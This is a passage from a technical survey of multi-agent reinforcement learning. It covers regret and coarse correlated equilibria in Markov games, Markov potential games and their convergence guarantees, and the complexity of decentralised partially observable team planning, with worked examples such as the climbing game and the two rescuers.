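In a matrix game, an agent can work out from the record what another action would have earned, because the payoff depends only on the agents' actions, which are known. In a Markov game, another action could have led to states that never occurred. *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, 2026) points out that it also changes what every agent learns. If a robot had always insisted on going first, its partner would have gathered different data and adopted different policies, so the robot's regret can't be calculated from the record alone. D'Andrea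 and Light know of no proof that independent learners can keep this kind of regret low in one long run of a general Markov game.

The comparison is easier to define if the agents play separate episodes and keep their policies fixed within each one. An agent can then ask how much a different policy μᵢ would have earned against the policies that the others actually used:

Regᵢ(T) = max over μᵢ of Σₜ [ Vᵢ(s₁; μᵢ, π₋ᵢ,ₜ) − Vᵢ(s₁; πₜ) ],

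where s₁ is the starting state and πₜ the joint policy in episode t.

An agent can have no regret at any single state and still have regret over its policy as a whole. Suppose a robot works in a front room and could instead search the left or right side of a back room. On odd days its partner leaves the door to the back room open and puts a parcel on the left. On even days the partner locks the door and puts the parcel on the right. Over all days, left and right are equally good, so a robot that would search at random has no regret about its back-room policy. But the robot can enter only on odd days, when the parcel is on the left, so a policy of going to the back room and searching left would have found a parcel every second day.

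In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) argue that the main obstacle is how regret is weighted across states. A policy's regret gives more weight to the states that the policy would visit often, and these weights depend on the other agents' policies, which keep changing and which the learner can't observe.

### Learning a CCE with shared randomness

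Two methods learn a CCE by controlling how the agents reuse their records. Both work on games of H steps, so in a discounted game the agents stop each episode once the remaining rewards hardly matter.

Three groups, one of them Jin, Liu, Wang and Yu, published versions of V-learning in 2021. For every step and state, each agent keeps an estimate of the state's value and a low-regret rule for choosing its own action. After acting, it adds its reward to its estimated value of the next state and gives the sum to the low-regret rule as the action's payoff. It also moves its value estimate for the state it acted in towards the sum plus a bonus for states it has rarely visited.

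In V-learning, no agent keeps a table of joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions, and a method that has to try them all needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of agents. The amount V-learning needs grows with the size of the largest individual action set, which is five here.

V-learning outputs a procedure for reusing the agents' policies from training. At the first state, the agents jointly draw one of their past visits to it, with more weight on recent ones, and each uses the policy it had at that visit. At the next state, they draw from their visits to that state in episodes before the one containing the visit they just drew, and so on. Their behaviour in a state therefore depends on earlier draws, so the policy isn't Markov.

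SPoCMAR, by Daskalakis and colleagues, was the first method to learn a Markov CCE without exponential growth in the number of agents. It works as follows:

1. The agents keep a list of the pairs of step and state that they know how to reach, with a joint policy for reaching each one. The list starts empty.
2. They learn the last step first and work backwards. To learn step h, they follow a listed policy or random play for h − 1 steps, and then each agent chooses an action with its own low-regret rule. The payoff given to the rule is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. If the pair isn't on the list, the rule receives the highest possible payoff instead.
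3. The new policy for a state at step h picks one of the visits from step 2 at random and repeats the joint action taken there. The average payoff over these visits becomes the estimated value of the state.
4. Once they have a policy for every step, the agents run it repeatedly and count which pairs it reaches often enough. They add any new pairs to the list and go back to step 2. If there are none, they keep the policy and stop.

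This method is backward induction with learning in place of a linear program. While the agents learn step h, their policies for later steps stay fixed, so they face an ordinary matrix game at each state, and low regret gives a CCE of that game. The high payoffs for unfamiliar pairs encourage exploration. They also protect the final policy against deviations toward unfamiliar states, because they can only overstate what an agent would gain from such a deviation.

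The policy has an error of at most ε after about H¹⁰S³A/ε³ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, where S is the number of states and A is the size of the largest action set. This bound is polynomial, but for discounted games 1/(1 − γ) replaces H, so with γ = 0.9 the factor H¹⁰ becomes ten billion, and the bound doesn't show that the method is practical.

In both methods, the agents need shared randomness but no other communication. Each agent stores only its own past behaviour, and all of them use a common random number to choose which visit to replay. V-learning needs these numbers only when the agents run the finished policy, but SPoCMAR also needs them during training, because its agents run saved policies to explore. Sharing randomness is easy if one designer builds all the agents and can give each the same seed for a pseudorandom number generator, but much harder if the machines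 come from different manufacturers.

### Learning without shared randomness

Dylan Foster, Golowich and Kakade showed in 2023 that learning can be intractable for agents without shared randomness. If independent learners have low regret over T episodes, drawing one of their T joint policies at random gives a CCE. Within each policy, the agents randomise independently. They proved that finding a list of such policies that gives a CCE is PPAD-hard if the list's length must be polynomial, even for a central algorithm that knows the game and controls every agent. If the agents don't know the game, they can need exponentially many episodes in the number of agents, however much computation they do.

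The proof uses a matrix game whose Nash equilibrium is hard to find, and has the agents play it many times. Suppose they draw one policy from a list of T at the start. An agent considering whether to deviate can watch its opponent's actions and work out which policies the opponent is likely to be using. This takes a number of rounds proportional to log T, so it doesn't take long even when T is a million. The agent can then predict how the opponent will randomise and best-respond to it. If it still can't gain by deviating, the agents must already have been close to a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game in some round, and a computer can recover that equilibrium from the list. The argument doesn't apply to SPoCMAR and V-learning because they draw a new shared number at every step, which creates too many combinations for an agent to identify.

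Yorulmaz and colleagues looked for the best that agents can do under these restrictions. In their method, each agent runs optimistic mirror descent, a relative of the optimistic gradient steps used in zero-sum games, separately at every state. Policies for early steps change slowly and policies for late steps change quickly. At step h of H, the step size is

ηₕ = η₀ T^(−αₕ),  where αₕ = (3(H − h) + 1)/(3H + 1).

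For H = 3, T = 10,000 and η₀ = 1, the step sizes are about 0.0016, 0.025 and 0.4. How often a given policy would visit a late state depends only on what the other agents do at earlier steps. If their early policies hardly change, the hidden weights hardly change either, and low regret at each state nearly adds up to low regret overall. In the back-room example, the partner could no longer lock and unlock the door on alternate days.

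After T episodes, the record of policies is a CCE with an error of order T^(−3/(3H + 1)), even against deviations that depend on the history. The error falls much more slowly as the game length H grows. Reducing it to a tenth takes about 20 times as many episodes if H = 1, and about 20 billion times as many if H = 10.

Discounting limits the number of steps that matter to about log(1/ε), so the number of episodes is quasi-polynomial in 1/ε. For a fixed discount factor and error, it is polynomial in the number of agents. But with γ = 0.9, costs of at most 1 per step and ε = 0.1, the agents still have to consider 51 steps, and the guarantee requires more than 10⁵¹ episodes even without its constants.

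These figures assume that after every episode each agent learns the exact value of each of its actions in every state. Agents that see only their own states, actions and costs have to estimate these values. To do so, they hold their policies fixed for blocks of episodes and keep exploring. The guarantee also requires that they reach every state with at least some minimum probability.

The method does much better in practice than its bound suggests. Yorulmaz and colleagues tested it on four small games, including a routing game and a three-player public-goods game. The error fell in all four, both over 1,000 episodes with exact values and over 500,000 episodes with estimated values.

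The lower bound assumes the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD. If that hypothesis holds, then for any fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a polynomially long list of policies that forms a CCE when the permitted error shrinks as a sufficiently high inverse power of the game's size. A quasi-polynomial method may therefore be close to optimal, although the upper and lower bounds still differ.

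### What standard algorithms reach when they never settle

Most engineers give every agent a standard algorithm, such as actor-critic or policy gradient, instead of using these specialised methods. D'Andrea and Light introduce a new concept, the *Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium*, to describe what a run of such algorithms has in common with an equilibrium if the policies keep changing.

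Imagine stopping the run at a random moment and freezing everyone's policies. An agent sees the current state but doesn't know which policies are in force. Before it learns what its own policy would do, it may commit to a fixed action b for this one step. From the next step on, everyone follows the frozen policies, including the agent itself. The run is in equilibrium if no such commitment pays on average. Formally, a Markov Bayes CCE is a probability distribution over joint policies π, each made up of independent stationary policies, together with the states they visit. It must satisfy

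E[ Qᵢ(s, b, a₋ᵢ; π) − Qᵢ(s, a; π) | s ] ≤ 0

for every agent i, every action b and every state s that occurs. Here Qᵢ(s, a; π) is the immediate reward from joint action a plus γ times the expected value of the next state under π. "Bayes" refers to what the state reveals about the policies, since some policies visit it more often than others.

With only one state, this is an ordinary CCE. If the distribution contains a single joint policy, and that policy visits every state, the policy is a Markov perfect equilibrium. So if the agents' policies settle and keep visiting every state, they settle on a Markov perfect equilibrium.

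D'Andrea and Light illustrate the difference with an investment game. Two firms share a market that is either low (state 0) or high (state 1). Each firm earns 1 per step in the high state and nothing in the low state, and investing costs 1/2. In the low state, the market moves to the high state with probability 1/3 if one firm invests, 2/3 if both do, and 0 if neither does. In the high state, the market stays high with probability 3/4 whatever the firms do, so neither invests there. The discount factor is 0.8.

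Let x and y be the probabilities with which firms 1 and 2 invest in the low state. Investing costs firm 1 an immediate 1/2 and raises the chance of the high state by 1/3. Solving for the values of the two states gives firm 1 a net gain from investing of

(1 − 2y)/(6 + 4x + 4y).

Firm 1 therefore wants to invest if and only if firm 2 invests less than half the time, and the same is true for firm 2. The stationary equilibria, written as the two firms' investment probabilities, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). Stationary CCEs have the same three pairs of probabilities. A shared signal adds no others because each firm's rewards and the transition probabilities depend only on how often each firm invests.

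Markov Bayes CCEs fill a whole region. For example, suppose the firms use policies (⅔, 0) for half of their time in the low state and (0, ⅔) for the other half. If firm 1 commits to investing, it gains as much in the first case as it loses in the second, and committing not to invest never helps. Neither commitment raises its average payoff, so this is a Markov Bayes CCE in which each firm invests a third of the time. At the other extreme, each firm invests 12/17 of the time (about 71%). The market moves from low to high with probability 1/3 per step in every stationary equilibrium, but this probability ranges from 22% to 47% across the Markov Bayes CCEs. A designer who predicted the firms' behaviour from the stationary equilibria could therefore be far off.

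A Markov Bayes CCE allows so much partly because it rules out only gains from one-step deviations. For a single fixed policy, this also rules out gains from longer deviations, but for a mixture of policies, an agent can still gain by changing its policy permanently. In the example with (⅔, 0) and (0, ⅔), a firm that always invested in the low state would raise its average value there from 0.962 to 0.974 if the other firm didn't react.

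Learners reach a Markov Bayes CCE if they have low regret about their choice of action at each state and estimate the values of the current joint policy accurately. D'Andrea and Light define a measure of regret that compares each choice with a fixed action, assuming that everyone then continues with the policies of that moment, so the measure doesn't require knowing how the others would have learned in a different history. With n agents, this regret is at most the average regret at the individual states plus 2n times the average error in the value estimates.

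Two common designs, policy gradient and actor-critic, provably have both properties. The proof for policy gradient covers every finite discounted Markov game, while the proof for actor-critic also requires that agents acting at random can eventually get from any state to any other.

| | Actor-critic | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent observes | The state, everyone's actions and its own reward | The state, its own action and its own reward |
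| When it updates | After every step of one long run | Between episodes, at the same time as the others |
| How fast the regret falls | T^(−r) after T steps, for any r below 1/(2n(d + 1) + 4) | E^(−1/3) after E episodes |
| Data needed to halve the bound in the investment game | Over 4,000 times as much | 8 times as much |

In an actor-critic algorithm, the critic estimates values and the actor uses them to adjust the policy. The proof requires the critic to learn faster than the actor, so that its estimates keep up with the changing policies. The number d is the largest number of steps in the shortest route between any two states when the agents act at random. The rate worsens as n and d grow because some states and joint actions are reached only when all the agents explore at the same time. With ten agents and d = 5, r is below 1/124. The policy-gradient method has a better rate, but it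 needs episodes that restart from a fixed distribution of states.

The set can't be made smaller without assuming more about the learners. D'Andrea and Light show that for every Markov Bayes CCE, some algorithms with the two properties converge to it. But they construct these algorithms for that purpose, and a particular actor-critic or policy-gradient method may reach only part of the set.

The guarantee is stronger in large populations where the next state depends on an average of everyone's actions, as when traffic now affects congestion later. Each agent then has little influence on the transitions, so averaging the agents' behaviour at each state gives an approximate stationary CCE. With γ = 0.9 and 1,000 agents who can each shift the next-state probabilities by at most 0.001, the error is at most 0.018 per step, for rewards between 0 and 1. This doesn't contradict the hardness of stationary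 CCEs, because the hardness proofs use games in which single agents have a large influence on the next state.

To find out which part of the set a particular algorithm reaches, a designer can simulate it or approximate its path. Kerzreho (2025), in *Homogenization of Multi-Agent Learning Dynamics in Finite-State Markov Games*, shows that when agents learn slowly, the state changes many times before their policies move noticeably. The policies therefore follow the average direction of their updates, and an ordinary differential equation approximates their path over any fixed stretch of learning, even if the path never settles. The approximation requires updates and policies that vary smoothly with the learned parameters, and enough exploration to keep the states mixing. The bound on its error halves when the learning rate falls by a factor of 32. A designer can solve the equation from many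 starting points to see whether the agents settle, cycle or drift before running them.

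## Potential games and team games, where independent learning works

Independent learners cycle in matching pennies because an improvement for one player is a loss for the other. In a potential game, whenever one agent changes its own behaviour, a single function shared by all agents changes by the amount that agent gains or loses. Agents that pursue their own rewards therefore all increase the same function, and they reach an equilibrium without knowing anything about one another.

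### Potential games with a single round

A one-round game is a potential game if some function φ of the joint action satisfies

rᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, every pair of its actions and all actions of the others. If agents take turns switching to better actions, φ rises at every switch. There are only finitely many joint actions, so the switching must end, and it can end only at an equilibrium.

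A team game is a potential game in which φ is the shared reward. If the two robots get only one attempt at the door, their game is also a potential game, with φ = 0 if both yield, 1 if exactly one goes and −0.9 if both go. For example, if robot 2 goes and robot 1 switches from Yield to Go, robot 1's payoff falls from 0.9 to −1, and φ falls by the same 1.9.

Congestion games are the best-known class. Each agent chooses a resource, such as a road or a server, and its reward cₑ(k) depends only on the resource e and the number k of agents using it. The potential is

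φ = Σₑ [ cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(kₑ) ],

where kₑ is the number of users of resource e. An agent that joins a resource with k users adds cₑ(k + 1) to this sum, which is exactly the reward it receives there.

### Markov potential games

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, apply the same idea to policies and values. A Markov game is a Markov potential game if there is a function Φ such that

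Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, every state s and all stationary policies. Equivalently, each agent's value is the potential plus a term that its own policy can't affect:

Vᵢ(s; π) = Φ(s; π) + Uᵢ(s; π₋ᵢ).

Any policy that maximises the potential is an equilibrium. Let μ be a distribution that gives every state a positive probability, and let π maximise the average potential Φ(μ; π). If agent i could gain by switching to πᵢ′, the potential would rise by the same amount, but it is already at its maximum. So no agent can gain, and because μ covers every state, π is a Markov perfect equilibrium. A maximiser exists because Φ is continuous and the set of policies is closed and bounded.

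There is also a deterministic equilibrium. Suppose a joint policy maximises the potential. With the other agents' policies fixed, agent i faces an MDP, which has a deterministic optimal policy. Agent i's current policy is also optimal, so switching to the deterministic one leaves its value, and therefore the potential, unchanged. The new joint policy still maximises the potential, so the other agents can switch in the same way, one at a time, until no agent randomises. A switch may change the other agents' values, but the argument only needs the potential to stay at its maximum.

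### Which games qualify

If the rewards at every state form a potential game, each of the following conditions is enough to make the whole a Markov potential game:

- The agents' actions do not affect the transitions.
- The game is a team game.
- Each agent has its own state, which only its own actions influence, and the potential at each step also records what an agent gains from a change in its own state. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, use this condition and extend it to agents with only partial observations.

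Without such a condition, a game can be a potential game at every state and still not be a Markov potential game. In an example from Leonardos and colleagues, agent A earns 2 per step in state 0 and agent B earns 2 per step in state 1, whatever they do. Each state is trivially a potential game because actions don't affect the immediate rewards. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and the state changes only if their choices differ. In state 0, A wants to match and B wants to differ, so they are playing matching pennies over the next state. No deterministic equilibrium exists, so the game can't be a Markov potential game.

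The two robots at the door have similar interests, and their rewards in every state form a potential game, but the full game is not a Markov potential game. If it were, a change in robot 1's policy would shift V₁ − V₂ by the same amount whatever robot 2's policy was. When robot 2 always yields, robot 1's switch from yielding to going raises V₁ − V₂ from 0 to 0.1. When robot 2 flips a coin, the same switch raises it from −0.09 to 0.09, almost twice as much. The shifts differ because the robots' policies also determine how long they wait, and the waiting time scales both robots' payoffs.

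The doorway game does have an *ordinal* potential, a function that always changes in the same direction as a robot's value when that robot alone changes its policy, though not by the same amount. If the robots go with probabilities p and q, one such function is −(p − 0.232)(q − 0.232).

Conversely, a Markov potential game can contain a zero-sum state, as an example by Leonardos and colleagues shows. Two agents play matching pennies in that state, and at the next step each receives the other's payoff from that round, scaled up to offset the discount. Each agent's total discounted payoff over the two steps is therefore zero whatever they play, so their interests no longer conflict.

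### Why independent gradients climb the potential

The term Uᵢ doesn't depend on agent i's policy, so the gradient of Vᵢ with respect to that policy equals the gradient of Φ. If every agent takes a gradient step on its own value, together they take one gradient step on Φ. Projecting each agent's updated policy back onto valid probabilities is also equivalent to projecting the joint policy. Simultaneous independent learning is therefore gradient ascent on Φ, although no agent computes Φ or needs to know that it exists.

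The convergence proof has three steps:

1. The gradient of Φ changes at a limited rate, at most β = 2nγA/(1 − γ)³ times the change in policy, where A is the largest number of actions any agent has. With a step size of 1/β, every update raises the potential by an amount that grows with the square of the update's length.
2. The potential is bounded, so the updates can't all be long. After enough of them, the agents must reach a policy where the next update is very short.
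3. At such a point, no agent can improve much by a small change. As in the result of Barakat and colleagues on convex Markov games, an agent that can't improve by a small change can't improve by a large one either, so the policy is close to an equilibrium.

For ordinal potentials, Leonardos and colleagues expect convergence in the long run but have no rate for it. In the doorway game, small gradient steps do converge. The cycle between colliding and waiting arose because the robots switched completely to a best response. If one robot starts out slightly more likely to go, the gradient steps widen the difference until that robot always goes and the other always yields. If both start with exactly the same probability of going, however, they stay equal and end at the inefficient symmetric equilibrium.

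### How fast the agents get there

With exact gradients, Leonardos and colleagues prove that at least one of the first

T = 16 n γ D² S A Φ_max / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε²)

joint policies is an ε-equilibrium, where S is the number of states and Φ_max is the largest value of the potential. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with n, but T is only proportional to n. *Gradient Play In Stochastic Games* also reports linear growth in the number of agents.

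The factor D, the distribution mismatch coefficient, is the largest ratio, over all policies and states, of the discounted share of time a policy spends in a state to the probability of starting there. If training starts in a state 1% of the time and some policy would spend half its time there, D is at least 50, which multiplies the bound by at least 2,500. Agents get only a weak gradient signal about states they rarely visit, so they can remain far from a best response there.

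Agents need much more data when they have to estimate gradients from play, though later work has reduced the amount. Natural policy gradient adjusts each step for how strongly it changes the action probabilities. Sun and co-authors found that it needs fewer iterations if the best action is better than the others by a clear margin, according to the review of the field in Etesami's 2026 paper on approximate potentials.

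| Result | What the agents have | Growth with error ε | Cost of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and co-authors | Exact values and a clear margin | ε⁻¹ | 2 times |
| Leonardos and colleagues | Exact gradients | ε⁻² | 4 times |
| Barakat and colleagues | A simulator | ε⁻⁴ | 16 times |
| Barakat and colleagues | Their own play | ε⁻⁵ | 32 times |
| Leonardos and colleagues | Their own play | ε⁻⁶ | 64 times |

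Barakat and colleagues get their improvement by averaging batches of episodes, and their bounds also cover objectives that depend on how often events occur. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges In Markov Potential Games* gives a stronger guarantee. It proves that the agents' current policies converge even with constant learning rates, whereas the bound above guarantees only that at least one policy during the run is good.

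The way a program represents its policy also affects how well independent learning works. Many programs use softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of a learned score. Zhang, Mei and Dai (2022) point out in *On The Global Convergence Rates Of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play* that this creates policies with zero gradient that are not equilibria. The gradient for an action's score is proportional to the action's probability, so if a program has almost stopped using a good action, gradient updates barely raise that action's score.

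### A congestion experiment

Leonardos and colleagues tested independent policy gradient on a game with eight agents and four facilities, A to D. Each agent earns its facility's weight times the number of agents there, and D has the highest weight. But if more than four agents choose the same facility, the game moves from a safe state to a "distancing" state, where every agent's reward is much lower. It returns to the safe state only when no facility has more than two agents.

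The agents learned from batches of 20 episodes of 20 steps each, with γ = 0.99. In all ten runs, they split evenly between C and D in the safe state, which is the most crowding possible without triggering the penalty. In the distancing state, two agents went to each facility, which restored the safe state at once. The outcome was the same when each agent had a different, randomly chosen learning rate.

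The learning rate was 0.0001, about 6,000 times what the theorem allows. With D = 2, Φ_max = 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, the theorem's bound is about 4 × 10¹⁵ updates, so it is little use for predicting how long training takes in practice. However, with a learning rate of 0.001, the agents didn't converge consistently.

In this game, the agents' actions affect the transitions and the agents have different rewards, so it meets neither of the two simplest conditions for a Markov potential game. Many realistic games also fail to meet either condition.

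### Potentials that are only approximately right

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, note a lack of real-world examples that provably are Markov potential games. They therefore allow the potential to be wrong by a limited amount. In a Markov α-potential game,

| [Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)] − [Φ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)] | ≤ α

for every agent, state and change of policy. Every finite Markov game satisfies this for some α, so the definition is informative only when α is small compared with what the agents stand to gain or lose. A maximiser of Φ is an α-equilibrium, because a deviation can't raise the potential and therefore gains the agent at most α.

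In the doorway game, the average of the two robots' values is a potential with α = 0.091, which is small given that their values range from −10 to 1.

Guo and colleagues derive general bounds on α for two kinds of games. If each agent's reward differs from a common team reward by at most κ, then α is at most 2κ/(1 − γ)². In the door example, where the payoffs in the table differ from their average by at most 0.05, this bound is 10, over a hundred times the value just calculated. For congestion games with states, the bound is proportional to the numbers of states and resources and to how strongly usage affects the transitions, and inversely proportional to the number of agents. But each agent's reward in that model is also inversely proportional to the number of agents, so adding agents doesn't make the bound smaller relative to what each can earn.

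A designer can use optimisation to look for a tighter estimate of α. Guo and colleagues restrict the search to potentials that are the discounted value of some one-step reward φ(s, a), then choose φ to minimise the largest mismatch y over all agents, states and policies. The problem is linear in φ and y but has infinitely many constraints, one for each combination of policies, so it needs special methods. In a three-player example, the estimate grew much more slowly with γ than the general bound did. An algorithm that overlooks the worst combination of policies will underestimate α.

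Learning can magnify the error. Guo and colleagues measure it by Nash regret, the average over a run of the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy. For independent gradient ascent, ignoring constants, the bound is

√(D̃An) / (1 − γ)^(9/4) × (C/T + n²α)^(1/4),

where C is the range of the potential and D̃ is a version of the mismatch coefficient that is never below 1. The term n²α doesn't shrink with more training, because at every step the agents may lose that much potential without noticing. With eight agents, four actions, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.0001, a maximiser of the potential would be within 0.0001 of an equilibrium. The bound on what learners reach never falls below about 280, although no value in such a game exceeds 10.

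Measured regret was far lower than the bound. Guo and colleagues say the looseness of their bounds may limit the theory to games with small α. In a variant of the congestion experiment, each facility had its own congested state. When D was congested, four agents moved to C, the next-best facility, and two stayed at D until it recovered.

Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, proves bounds on Nash regret for agents that see only the state, their own action and their own cost. If the agents hold their policies fixed while collecting samples, the bound has a term that falls as T^(−1/4). If they learn from one continuous run and update after every step, that term falls as T^(−2/15). Reducing it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much data in the first case and about 30 million times as much in the second. The bounds also include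 terms for α, for errors in the agents' estimates and for each agent's influence on the transitions, which remain however long the agents train.

These bounds contain no mismatch coefficient. Etesami instead assumes that agents who keep exploring have some minimum chance of visiting any given state within a fixed number of steps. If the potential is the discounted value of a one-step function, as in Guo and colleagues' search, α is added to the regret once.

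Etesami applies the results to congestion games in which each resource has its own state. In one example, job owners choose among machines whose queues or processing conditions change with load. Each owner sees the machines' states and its own delays, and learns where to send jobs without a central scheduler. The regret that remains after long training vanishes as the coupling between the resources goes to zero.

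### The equilibrium can still be poor

Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result, because the potential tracks changes in each agent's own reward, which may conflict with the group's interest. In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. This is a potential game with φ = 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 for a lone defector and 3 for mutual defection. Agents that maximise this potential both defect, which is the worst outcome for the pair. A designer who can choose the rewards can avoid this by making the potential match the group's objective.

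Even in a team game, where the potential is the shared reward, agents can stop at an inferior equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier's climbing game (1998) is the standard example. Both agents receive the payoff in the table.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is for both agents to choose A, but an agent learning alone sees only the average payoff of each of its own actions. While its partner is still exploring all three actions equally, A's average payoff is −6.3, while C's is 1.7 for agent 1 and 3.7 for agent 2. A's average payoff is positive only if the partner is at least 2.7 times as likely to choose A as B.

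If both agents start with equal probabilities and follow their gradients in small steps, they first shift towards C, where they get 5. Agent 1 then switches to B, which earns 6 against C, and agent 2 follows because B earns 7 against B. They stop there, because an agent that changed to A alone would lower the reward from 7 to −30, and neither can arrange for the other to switch at the same time. The shared reward has risen throughout, as the theory requires, but it stays at 7 instead of reaching 11.

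The result therefore depends on the starting point. If both agents begin with a strong preference for A, the same learning rule takes them to 11. A central planner would find the 11 by comparing the nine entries in the table. *Convergence And Price Of Anarchy Guarantees Of The Softmax Policy Gradient* extends the price of anarchy, the ratio of the group's result at the worst equilibrium to the best possible result, to Markov potential games. This ratio measures how much a group can lose by settling at the wrong equilibrium, but it doesn't help the agents find a better one.

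## Agents that cannot see the full state, and very large groups

The results so far assume that every agent sees the current state. A robot usually sees only what its own sensors detect, and it may not know what its partners have seen. A **partially observable Markov game** includes this limit. When joint action a leads to state s′, the agents receive observations o₁, …, oₙ with probability Z(o₁, …, oₙ | s′, a). Agent i sees only oᵢ and its own actions, so its policy bases each action on its past observations and actions. A Nash equilibrium is defined as before, but with these history-dependent policies.

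If all agents share one reward, the model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or **Dec-POMDP**. With only one agent, it is a POMDP, the standard model with a hidden state.

### Reasoning about what others have seen

Garrido-Merchán gives a small example of a Dec-POMDP. Two rescuers are looking for a victim, who is equally likely to be behind the left door or the right one. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct 80% of the time, then must enter a door without talking to the other. The team scores 10 if both enter the victim's room and −10 if both enter the empty one. It receives a penalty if they split up.

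If both follow their signals, they are both right 64% of the time, both wrong 4% of the time and split up 32% of the time. With a penalty of −2 for splitting up, their expected payoff is 5.36, and no other pair of rules does better. With a penalty of −20, it is −0.4, so they do better by ignoring their signals and always entering one agreed door, which has an expected payoff of 0. A planner who saw both signals could get 6 with either penalty.

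Following the signals is still an equilibrium when the penalty is −20. If rescuer 1's signal points left, the probability that rescuer 2's does too is 0.68. Rescuer 1's expected payoff is then −0.4 for entering the left door and −13.6 for entering the right, so it can't gain by changing its rule alone. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, call such a pair of rules person-by-person optimal and warn that it can be arbitrarily worse than the best joint policy.

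A single agent that cannot see the full state can plan from a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, instead of its full history. In a team, a belief about the state is not enough. After a left signal, rescuer 1 believes with probability 0.8 that the victim is on the left, but its best choice also depends on what rescuer 2 will do, and therefore on what rescuer 2 has seen. In longer tasks, rescuer 2's choice depends in turn on what it thinks rescuer 1 has seen, and in general this nesting has no end.

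### Why team planning is NEXP-complete

Two agents with two actions and two possible observations per step have 16,384 deterministic joint policies over three steps, about a billion over four and about 5 × 10¹⁸ over five. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved that no general method can avoid this kind of growth. Their paper, *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, is the conference version of a 2002 journal article and went online in 2013. It shows that deciding whether a team of two or more agents can earn at least a given total reward, in a task with fewer steps than states, is NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

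NEXP-completeness rules out any polynomial-time algorithm, whereas PPAD-hardness does not. Exact methods probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case. Solving an ordinary MDP takes polynomial time, and known exact methods for a POMDP of this length take exponential time.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The task is to fill an n-by-n grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. It becomes a team problem as follows:

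1. The environment picks two grid positions at random, one bit at a time, and shows each agent only one of them.
2. Each agent names a tile for its position.
3. The team gets 0 if the answers could belong to one valid tiling, and −1 otherwise. For example, agents with the same position must name the same tile, and agents with adjacent positions must name tiles that match.

Neither agent knows which position the other has, so they can be sure of getting 0 only if they have agreed on a valid tiling of the whole grid in advance. On a grid with about a million rows and a million columns, the game needs only about 80 steps to pick the two positions, but the tiling must cover about 10¹² positions, so a short game can require an enormous policy.

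Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is also NEXP-complete for three or more agents that could determine the state by pooling their observations, so hidden information about the world is only part of the difficulty. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem becomes easier, NP-complete, if each agent also has its own part of the state and its actions affect only that part and its own observations. Each agent can then act on its current local state instead of its whole history, so its policy is short enough to write down.

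### The common-information method

In many teams, the agents share some of what they know, perhaps after a delay. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, use this shared part to turn the team problem into a single-agent one:

1. Divide what each agent knows at time t into common information Cₜ, which every agent has and never forgets, and private information Lᵢ.
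2. Imagine a coordinator who sees only Cₜ. It can't choose good actions directly, because these depend on private information. Instead it gives each agent a *prescription* Γᵢ, which is a table that assigns an action to every possible value of Lᵢ.
3. Each agent looks up its private information in its table and takes the action listed there.
4. The coordinator now faces a POMDP. The hidden state consists of the world's state and everyone's private information, the coordinator's action is the set of prescriptions, and its observation is whatever the agents share next.
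5. The coordinator keeps a belief b about this hidden state and works backwards from the last step:

Vₜ(b) = max over Γ of E[ r + Vₜ₊₁(b′) | b, Γ ],

where b′ is the belief after the next shared information arrives.

The coordinator's calculation uses only common information, so every agent can run it and then apply its own prescription, without an actual coordinator. Every joint strategy of the team corresponds to a coordinator strategy with the same value, so the coordinator's optimum is also the team's.

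Suppose both rescuers also hear a public report that says left or right. Each rescuer's rule must cover four combinations of report and signal, so each has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, and there are 256 pairs of rules. The coordinator can treat the two reports separately, comparing 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions for each, or 32 in total.

The drawback of the method is the number of prescriptions, which is Aᵏ for an agent with A actions and k possible values of private information. Garrido-Merchán calculates that three agents, each with four actions and eight private values, give about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations of prescriptions to consider for a single belief at a single step.

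The method therefore becomes much harder to use as agents take longer to share information. For example, two agents might each have two actions and two possible observations, and learn each other's actions and observations after d steps. Each agent's private information is then its last d observations, because its recent actions follow from these and the known prescriptions. There are 16 pairs of prescriptions if d = 1, 65,536 if d = 3 and about 2 × 10¹⁹ if d = 5. If the agents never share anything, private information grows throughout the task. The method is still exact, but the problem remains NEXP-hard.

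### Independent learning when the agents' states are separate

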